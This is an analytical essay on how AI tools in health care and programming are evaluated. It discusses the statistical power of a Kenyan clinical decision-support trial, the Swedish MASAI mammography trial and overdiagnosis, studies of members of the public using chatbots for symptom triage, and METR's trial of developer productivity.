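Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 to 1 percent. The failure rate in the group without AI was 2.0 percent, as they had assumed, although they write that failures were rarer than expected. The trial's size was the real problem, because it was too small to reliably detect a reduction of less than half.

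A reduction of 23 percent would lower the rate from 2.0 to 1.54 percent. By the formula used earlier for heart attack deaths, a trial needs about 12,900 patients per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that. It needs more if patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, because each additional patient then provides less new information. Statisticians multiply the sample size by the design effect:

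design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per officer and ρ is the correlation between the results of two patients of the same officer. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5, which a correlation of 0.0056 is enough to produce with 90 patients per officer. This design effect raises the required sample to about 19,300 patients per group, but the trial had about 4,700. If AI Consult prevented 23 percent of failures, the trial had slightly more than a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference.

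Hospitalization and death are less open to dispute than treatment failure, but much rarer. They affected 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without it. Detecting a 23 percent reduction in them would take about 143,000 patients, before allowing for the design effect. Agweyu and colleagues concluded from simulations that a trial of such events would need more than 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend theirs. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told NPR it would take about 139,000. Penda records some 400,000 visits a year, so it has enough patients, and the main difficulty would be getting their consent and phoning them all afterward.

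### Better notes, similar outcomes

One explanation is that AI Consult helps patients a little and the trial was too small to show it. The adjusted estimate corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. At five per 1,000, preventing one failure would cost only about $8 in model fees. The true benefit could also be larger than estimated, because officers in the two groups worked side by side and may have shared what they learned, and a software error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool.

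The first study, however, suggests a smaller benefit, because it found 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Even if every treatment failure resulted from such an error, preventing 13 percent of those errors would lower the failure rate only from 2.0 to about 1.75 percent, and a trial would need about 45,000 patients per group to detect the change. AI Consult could prevent 23 percent of failures only if it were better at preventing dangerous errors than ordinary ones. That is possible, since the red alerts target dangerous errors. In visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, diagnostic errors fell by 32 percent, twice the overall reduction.

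Many outcomes are also beyond the clinic's control. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, said in the University of Birmingham release that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up by themselves. The first study's figures support this. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits, yet only about 4 percent of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better. Most of the errors evidently made no difference to recovery within a week. Some may still matter in other ways, as when an unnecessary antibiotic wastes money and encourages resistant bacteria.

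A less favorable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. Graders saw only the officer's notes, and the software let officers copy GPT-4o's suggestions into them. A note could therefore earn a better grade for text that had little effect on how the officer treated the patient. The results for specific conditions fit this explanation because they show no clear improvement in what officers diagnosed or prescribed.

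Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this more directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. For 59 of the patients, academic doctors also rated both versions, using only the written records and test results.

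| Who rated the plans | Plans with an error before AI advice | Change after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors, 59 patients | 63% | 16 points lower |
| Physicians who had seen the same 59 patients | 93% | 4 points lower, not significant |
| Physicians who had seen the patients, all 450 rated | 64% | 1 point lower, not significant |

The academic doctors saw a clear improvement, but the physicians who had met the patients saw almost none. The health workers reported that the advice helped them provide better care in 95 percent of visits. A plan can fit the written record and still suit the patient badly, because the record won't include a symptom that the health worker never asked about.

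The physicians on site may have been wrong. Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 patients because the physicians had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had rated the two versions very differently. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academic doctors, who had more training, may have better understood the long-term risk.

The evidence from laboratory tests, which depends less on opinion, was mixed. After receiving the AI's advice, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary tests for malaria but more for urinary infections and anemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

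The 14-day follow-up in the Kenyan trial may also have been too short. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart problem home and his cold had cleared up, he would probably have counted as a success. The follow-up could also miss the harm from untreated high blood pressure, which can take years to cause a stroke. But a longer follow-up would reveal a benefit only if officers with AI Consult had found or treated more such cases. They made slightly fewer new diagnoses of high blood pressure, and 17 percent of the newly diagnosed patients started treatment, compared with 24 percent in the other group.

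The evidence suggests that the assistant helped patients slightly at most, and that it improved notes more than care. The result applies to GPT-4o in well-run urban clinics. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better, and think the tool might help more where care is already worse.

### Choosing an outcome for a general-purpose tool

Agweyu and colleagues do not settle what the main outcome should be in a trial of a general-purpose tool in a field as broad as primary care. A measure for one disease, such as blood pressure, is irrelevant to most patients. Death and hospitalization matter for every patient but are too rare for a trial of feasible size to detect an effect.

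Treatment failure was a compromise as an outcome measure. It covers patients with any illness and is more common than death, but it gives a lingering earache the same weight as a fatal infection. It also depends partly on whether patients choose to come back. The first study's finding about inappropriate drugs suggests that some patients stay away because they got the prescription they wanted. A tool that persuaded officers to refuse unnecessary antibiotics could therefore improve care but raise the measured failure rate, because more patients would return.

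OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) announced in January, five months before the trial's results appeared, that the company and the Gates Foundation would commit $50 million to AI for primary care in Africa. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) reports that the program is planned to begin in Rwanda and reach 1,000 clinics by 2028. A program of that size could include enough patients to measure an effect on hospitalization and death, provided that some clinics, chosen at random, start later than others and someone records patient outcomes in both groups.

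## AI in breast cancer screening

The Kenyan trial was too small to determine whether better notes led to better health. A Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), had about eleven times as many participants and a more clear-cut outcome. It tested AI in mammography, the X-ray examination that screens healthy women for breast cancer. The researchers first counted the cancers radiologists found with and without the AI, then waited two years to see how many cancers had gone undetected.

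### How the AI divided the work

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram every 18 to 24 months, and two radiologists normally read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites either to this double reading or to reading with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

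A commercial system called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image, but radiologists were supposed to view these marks only after reading the image without them. The researchers told radiologists to call back every woman in the riskiest 1 percent for further tests, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

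Radiologists could see the AI's scores while they read, but they made the final decision and recalled only 39 percent of the women in the highest-scoring category. The researchers wanted low scores to make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms and high scores to make them look harder. The trial therefore tested radiologists working with the AI, not the AI alone.

Only 7.2 percent of the examinations scored 10, so most needed one reader. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 versus 109,692), though the reduction in hours may have been different.

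### Three analyses

The researchers published three planned analyses, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion*. The first, a safety check on 80,033 women, tested whether radiologists would miss cancers if they did so much less reading. The second counted the cancers found at screening in the whole trial. The third, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal mammogram and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

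| Cancers per 1,000 women (95% interval) | Found at screening, first 80,033 women | Found at screening, all 105,915 women analyzed | Interval cancers, all women analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 6.1 (5.4–6.9) | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) |
| Double reading | 5.1 (4.4–5.8) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Ratio | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

In the safety check, the increase in detection just missed statistical significance, but the result was enough to show that detection had not dropped. In the full trial the increase was significant, with 338 cancers found with AI and 262 without. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without. Hernström and colleagues suggest that detection improved as the trial went on because radiologists learned to use the AI and came to trust it. Chance could also explain the change from 1.2 to 1.29.

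The trial was designed for the third analysis, a non-inferiority test meant to show that reading with AI was not worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if the data ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20 percent. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, below the limit of 1.20, so the AI passed. This kind of test suits a method that saves labor, because a screening program short of radiologists benefits from the AI even if patients do no better than before.

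The result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The 12 percent reduction is the difference between 93 cancers and 82, and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much by chance about four times in ten. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. By the formula used earlier for heart attack deaths, a trial would need more than half a million women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true reduction of this size.

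Some reports claimed more than the data supported. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* used "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, and Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* called the trial "the first time AI has been shown to improve the outcomes" of breast cancer patients. Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026), in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly describe the reduction as nonsignificant, although they also favor using AI.

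### Why finding more cancers may not help

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm. A woman of 74 with a slow-growing tumor may die of heart disease at 85 without ever noticing the tumor. If a mammogram reveals it, she has an operation she didn't need, and the screening program counts her as a success. A false positive is different because further tests show there is no cancer.

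Doctors can't tell which of their patients they have overdiagnosed, so researchers estimate the rate by comparing groups. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates for breast screening from about 10 to more than 50 percent. A British review panel that Bertolaccini and colleagues cite put the figure at 11 to 19 percent, depending on the method.

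Even a dangerous cancer may not be worth finding early. Suppose a woman will die of breast cancer at 68 whatever doctors do. If they find the tumor when she is 60 instead of 63, she survives eight years after diagnosis instead of five, but she lives no longer. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* (Webb, Berg and colleagues, 2024) calls this lead-time bias, and also cites trials of chest X-rays in which screening found more lung cancers without reducing deaths.

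A recent trial of a multi-cancer blood test shows how hard such results are to interpret. In *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026) randomized 142,250 people in England. In the first year, doctors diagnosed 21 percent more cancers in the tested group. But after three years, 706 people in that group had been diagnosed with one of 12 selected cancers at stage III or IV, the two most advanced stages, compared with 688 in the other group. Stage IV cancers alone were less common in the tested group, so the test may have helped doctors catch some cancers at stage III instead of stage IV. The team could not yet tell how many of the additional cancers were early diagnoses and how many were overdiagnoses.

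In MASAI, 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding tissue, and the other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not. Hernström and colleagues argue that many of the 76 were worth finding. The least aggressive form of the main in situ cancer did not increase, and radiologists found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, with AI and 6 without it. However, overdiagnosis is most plausible for the 33 additional invasive cancers that were grade I, the grade that tends to grow most slowly.

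Adding the interval cancers to those found at screening gives a better idea of what the AI changed.

| Number of cancers | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
| Larger than 20 mm, from either source | 82 | 96 |

If all 76 additional cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, but they fell by 11. Chance affects both numbers, but on these figures most of the additional cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening or not at all.

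The next round of screening could show whether the AI found cancers early or found harmless ones. If it found them early, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group next time, and the two groups' totals should converge. If it found harmless ones, the gap should remain. Italian researchers have made this comparison for tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a nearly three-dimensional image. *Italian guidelines for the use of digital breast tomosynthesis in breast cancer* (Venturelli, Deandrea and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding tomosynthesis to ordinary mammography raised detection by 51 percent, or 2.7 cancers per 1,000 women. After two rounds, the tomosynthesis group still had an excess of 2.5 per 1,000, which the guideline lists as potential overdiagnosis.

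Among women with dense breasts, by contrast, the excess disappeared. In one of the Italian trials, tomosynthesis found more cancers in these women in the first round, but the second round found cancer in 0.33 percent of them, compared with 0.60 percent in the other group. In total, 88 cancers were found in the tomosynthesis group and 83 in the other. The Italian panel concluded that tomosynthesis was probably finding dangerous cancers earlier in these women and recommended it for them, but expressed no preference for other women. The panel was unconvinced that tomosynthesis reduced interval cancers, although one pooled comparison had found 1.56 per 1,000 with it and 1.75 without, close to the figures in MASAI.

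A second screening round may be less informative for MASAI. Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, according to Lund University. If radiologists use it to read the next mammograms of both groups, they may find the same kind of harmless tumors in the women whose first mammograms were read without AI. The two groups' cancer totals would then converge even if AI causes overdiagnosis.

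Overdiagnosis can also inflate a test's sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening finds. Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8 percent (262 of 355) to 80.5 percent (338 of 420). If the AI had found 76 more tumors, all harmless, and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4 percent (338 of 431).

### Interval cancers as a surrogate outcome

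Interval cancers, which surface between screenings, avoid this problem when used as a surrogate outcome, or stand-in for deaths. Finding a tumor that would never have caused symptoms is unlikely to lower the count, because such a tumor would probably not have surfaced between screenings. The count falls when radiologists find tumors that would soon have surfaced. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes that interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive and to kill more often than cancers found at screening. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality".

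Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers. They judged that the original readers had missed 17 percent of the cancers, that 41 percent had not been visible, and that the rest had shown faint signs.

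A simple count also gives a small, treatable tumor the same weight as a deadly one, so Gommers and colleagues compared the types of interval cancer in the two groups. The AI group had fewer invasive cancers (75 vs. 89), fewer larger than 20 mm (38 vs. 48), and fewer of the subtypes with a poorer outlook (43 vs. 59). These differences are encouraging, but the categories overlap, so they are not three independent findings. Even the largest difference could be due to chance, since the ratio of 43 to 59 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.49 to 1.08.

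Preventing an interval cancer doesn't always prevent a death. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial*, a paper on the design of the blood test trial, describes some cancers as "born to be bad" because they resist treatment even when doctors find them early. Other cancers may respond just as well to treatment after symptoms appear.

### From detection to lives saved

Webb and colleagues advise against using a rise in early-stage cancers as evidence that screening works, because overdiagnosis can produce one. They consider a fall in advanced cancers a better candidate. In *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) set out when such a fall would mean fewer deaths. In their simulations of breast cancer, there are two early cancers for every advanced one, and the disease kills 40 percent of patients with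 advanced cancer and 10 percent of those with early cancer.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women with advanced cancer and 2,000 with early cancer, death rates of 40% and 10% would mean 400 and 200 deaths, or 600 in all. In this example, better screening then catches 150 of the advanced cancers while they are still early.

- If those 150 become as treatable as other early cancers, 340 women die of advanced cancer and 215 of early cancer. The total is 555, a drop of 7.5 percent.
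- If they remain as deadly as before, 60 of the 150 women still die, and the total stays at 600.

The number of advanced cancers falls by 15 percent in both cases. Finding another 500 harmless tumors would change neither total. Higher detection therefore predicts lives saved only if some of the additional cancers would have become dangerous, treating them earlier works better than treating them later, and the AI does not lead radiologists to overlook other dangerous tumors. The last condition is a slight concern in MASAI, where radiologists with AI found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram (31 compared with 40), though the difference could easily be chance.

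MASAI's closest equivalent to advanced cancers is the number of tumors larger than 20 mm, shown in the last row of the table above. There were 15 percent fewer with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 37 percent fewer to 14 percent more. The decrease is consistent with a reduction in deaths, but the evidence is too weak to establish that AI reduces them.

Health services have a reasonable case for adopting the AI without waiting for data on deaths. Trials have already shown that mammography saves lives. According to Bertolaccini and colleagues, breast cancer deaths fell by 23 percent among women aged 50 to 69 who were invited to screening. MASAI changed only how radiologists read the images. Webb and colleagues distinguish such updates from new kinds of screening, and note that health services replaced an older stool test for bowel cancer with a better one without direct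 evidence of its effect on deaths. This argument supports using AI to save radiologists' time more strongly than it supports claims that AI saves additional lives.

A trial that measured deaths would also be very slow. Webb and colleagues say such screening trials take 5 to 15 years. Those trials usually compare screening with no screening. The difference between one radiologist with AI and two without is probably much smaller, so a trial of AI would have to be larger too.

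### Why the researchers could measure this outcome

Hernström and colleagues linked the trial to Sweden's cancer registry, so they could follow the women without phoning them. They also checked the medical records of everyone who had been recalled. A laboratory examined tissue from each suspected tumor, which left less room for opinion than the Kenyan panel's judgments did.

A cancer counted as an interval cancer if it appeared before the next mammogram was due. Both groups had the same screening schedule, which matters because a program can reduce interval cancers by screening more often, even if its radiologists read mammograms no better.

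The AI also had only one task, involving one disease, so the researchers did not need a catch-all measure such as treatment failure, which the Kenyan trial used.

Interval cancers affect fewer than 2 women in 1,000, so the researchers calculated that they needed 100,000 participants. They could recruit that many because the trial took place within routine screening. The Swedish ethics authority did not require written consent. Women could opt out at their appointment, and 172 of the 106,106 who came did. By contrast, the English blood test trial had to invite about 1.5 million people to enroll 143,000.

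These conditions make the result reliable for the trial's own setting. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and that most of the radiologists were experienced. The trial also did not test whether radiologists lose skill after years of reading with AI, a risk that a later section covers. A program that buys a different system can check its own interval cancers against a registry, but it must wait two years for the answer, and a small program will have too few cases to tell a real change from chance.

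## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

The radiologists in the Swedish trial could use their training to judge the AI's scores. Someone at home with a bad headache has much less to judge a chatbot's answer by, and also has to work out what to tell it. Often they are deciding whether to see a doctor at all. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by the health research group KFF in which 41 percent of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before making that decision.

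*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots improve people's decisions about symptoms. The models did well when the researchers questioned them directly, but people who used them did no better than people who looked things up in their usual way.

### The experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a terrible headache, caused by bleeding around the brain. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

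The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups used language models: one had GPT-4o, one had Llama 3, and one had Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group supplied 600 responses. Naming one condition on the doctors' list was enough to count as correct.

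| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | at most about 48% | about 43% |

Both figures for the control group are estimates. The first is based on the group's odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times those of the people using models (95 percent interval 1.45 to 2.13). The second is based on the 43.0 percent accuracy of all four groups combined, since the groups barely differed.

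The gap between 95 percent and 34 percent, which has attracted the most attention, probably exaggerates the problem. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that gives a longer list has more chances to match. Choosing the right care also matters more to a patient than naming the disease. The models on their own chose correctly only 56 percent of the time on average, so a person who always followed their direct answers would often have sought the wrong kind of care.

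On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". That fits the results for naming conditions, but the study found no difference in choosing care. By the formula used earlier for heart attack deaths, 600 responses per group give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 43 to 51 percent, so the study could easily have missed an improvement of three or four points.

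### How the right answer got lost

The models named a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of their conversations with participants, compared with 91 to 99 percent when they had the full scenario. Some of this drop therefore happened because the models didn't get the information they needed. A larger drop came afterward, when participants left the relevant condition out of their final answers.

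Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, which are details doctors get by asking. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough for doctors to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

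The models also made mistakes of their own. One recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. In the headache scenario, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, who had also said that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, although sudden onset is a warning sign of bleeding. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because the other symptoms were alarming on their own and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

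Participants then had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, so participants chose little better than random. Some relied on the model's tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

People who had used GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

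### Exam questions and simulated patients

Testing people is slow and expensive, so developers usually rely on exam questions or on conversations with simulated users. Bean and colleagues checked whether either method would have predicted their results.

The exam questions were 236 items from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60 percent pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the benchmark while the people using it scored below 20 percent. Some of the benchmark scores for individual scenarios are too noisy to predict anything, since there were only 6 questions on tinnitus and 10 on bleeding around the brain. But noise can't explain why the benchmark score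 was higher than the participants' score in 56 of 60 comparisons.

To simulate users, the team had GPT-4o play the patient. They gave it the scenario, the same two questions and instructions to use lay language, and it then consulted one of the three models. The simulated users chose the right care 57 percent of the time and named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

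A simulation that overestimates everyone's performance could still be useful if it identified which scenarios people find hard. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line to the results for each model:

real accuracy = a + b × simulated accuracy

If b were 1, a scenario 10 points easier for simulated users would also be 10 points easier for real ones. For choosing care, b was between 0.20 and 0.33, so the real difference would be 2 or 3 points. For naming conditions, b was −0.01 for two models and −0.17 for the third, so the simulated results did not help predict the real ones. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but none supports replacing real users with simulated ones.

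One reason is that the simulated patients were nearly identical. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right care either all ten times or never. Real participants differed in what they noticed, what they typed and what they believed.

Researchers still use simulated users, and some check them first. *Ask or Answer* (2026), which trains models to respond to health misinformation, had human raters judge whether each simulated user kept to its assigned level of health literacy and strength of belief. A simulated patient could pass this check and still describe its symptoms more completely than a real person would, or pick the right diagnosis from a list more often. To detect such differences, researchers have to run the same task with people, as Bean and colleagues did.

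### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its advice on how urgently to seek care, known as triage, within days of the launch. No members of the public took part. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results. The team varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 prompts. For each prompt, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department".

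News coverage focused on the finding that the chatbot under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure comes from 64 responses about just two illnesses. After a reviewer questioned the small number, the team tested four textbook emergencies as well.

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 32 | 5 |
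| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

Across all six illnesses the rate is 17 percent. Neither 52 nor 17 percent is an estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers picked. The asthma failure is still serious. The chatbot noted a sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It also sent patients to a doctor in 65 percent of the cases where they could have stayed at home.

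This design shows what the chatbot recommends when it has an orderly account of the case and can't ask questions. Its strength is that researchers can change one detail and see how the responses change. For example, when the prompt described only the symptoms of a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the chatbot showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses. When the prompt also listed normal test results, it showed the banner in none of the 16. That fault would have been very hard to isolate in a study with real users. But the design doesn't show whether people would supply those details or follow the advice, which Bean and colleagues studied.

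### The replies

According to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that people are meant to ask follow-up questions and add context as they go, not get a single response to a scenario. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee had also objected that real patients would not write such prompts and that the chatbot might hedge if it could answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that they had used a single prompt template without testing other wordings.

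Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested other wordings on five models, using 17 scenarios of their own. Messages in a patient's style raised accuracy from 63.6 to 70.1 percent. The format mattered most for asthma. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter from A to D, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

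This shows that a multiple-choice format can cause failures, but doesn't establish that it caused this one. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health. When they gave GPT-5.2 the original symptom-only prompts, which also required a letter as the answer, it chose emergency care in all 16 variants of each case, asthma and ketoacidosis. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of the asthma variants and 9 of the ketoacidosis variants. Removing the exam-style instructions from the original prompts improved some models' results and worsened others'.

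The two teams also disagree about how results would change with real users. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results because people leave out details. Fraile Navarro and colleagues answer that people in a real conversation can also supply missing details in response to the model's follow-up questions, so results could be better or worse. Bean's participants could talk to the model for as long as they liked, and they still chose the right care less than half the time. This favors Ramaswamy and colleagues' view, at least for models from 2024.

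### Newer models and real symptoms

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three they tested. Better models still don't always give safe advice on test cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that, of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. A better score on such a test also doesn't mean that people will make better decisions, because most of the loss in accuracy in Bean's study occurred in the exchange between the model and the user.

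Bean's participants were also not ill. They had less reason to take care than someone in pain, but they were calmer and had a written description of the symptoms. These differences could bias the results in either direction.

In *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with symptoms of their own to one of five chatbots built on the company's Gemini model. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers counted a list as correct if the right diagnosis was among its top five, and the interviewing chatbots were about 28 percent more accurate on average than the user-led one.

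This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover details that people leave out. It doesn't address the later loss, because a person with five possible diagnoses still has to choose among them. The accuracy figures also depend on the 1,228 participants, about 9 percent, who reported a clinician's diagnosis. Breda and colleagues found that the chatbots' lists were more accurate than lists from doctors who read the same conversations, but the doctors could not ask their own questions.

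Another Google chatbot, AMIE, interviewed patients at a Boston clinic up to five days before an appointment. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 percent of cases. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that a physician watched every chat and never had to stop one, although physicians corrected or added to as many as six. The study had no comparison group, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. Because every patient already had an appointment, the study could not test whether the chatbot helps people decide to seek care.

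Few studies have observed that decision. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that the evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's advice rests largely on what they say they intend to do. One exception is a study of an AI symptom checker by Cotte and colleagues, which also looked at the care patients got. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, reports that it reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health care.

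## Programmers working with AI tools

Programmers can check an AI's answers more easily than patients can, because they can run the code to see whether it works. Even so, scores on coding tests have been poor predictors of how much time the tools save, and the time saved has become harder to measure.

### What a coding benchmark scores

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model gets the project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and writes a patch to fix it. The score is the share of problems for which the patch passes tests that the model has not seen.

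An employer wants working software sooner, and code that other programmers can understand and change years later. A patch can pass every test and still be hard to read, or break something no test covers. OpenAI points out that the tests often come from the original human fix, so a patch that solves the problem in another way may fail them.

A programmer submits a patch as a pull request. Usually another programmer reviews it and either asks for changes or merges it into the project. Researchers often count merged pull requests as a measure of productivity.

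### METR's 2025 trial

Early trials found that AI tools saved programmers time. For example, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, estimated that AI features cut the time 96 Google engineers needed for a set task by about 21 percent. But a task that researchers make up may suit the AI better than ordinary work does.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested AI tools on ordinary work. They recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The projects were mature and averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer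 could use AI for each task.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best available between February and June 2025. The team defined the effect as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Defining the tasks before random assignment prevented the common error of mistaking more output for more work done. With AI, a developer may write longer code or split a job into more pull requests without getting more done.

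| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterward | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the measured change in time was an increase of 2 to 39 percent. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the team used the developers' forecasts to correct for this.

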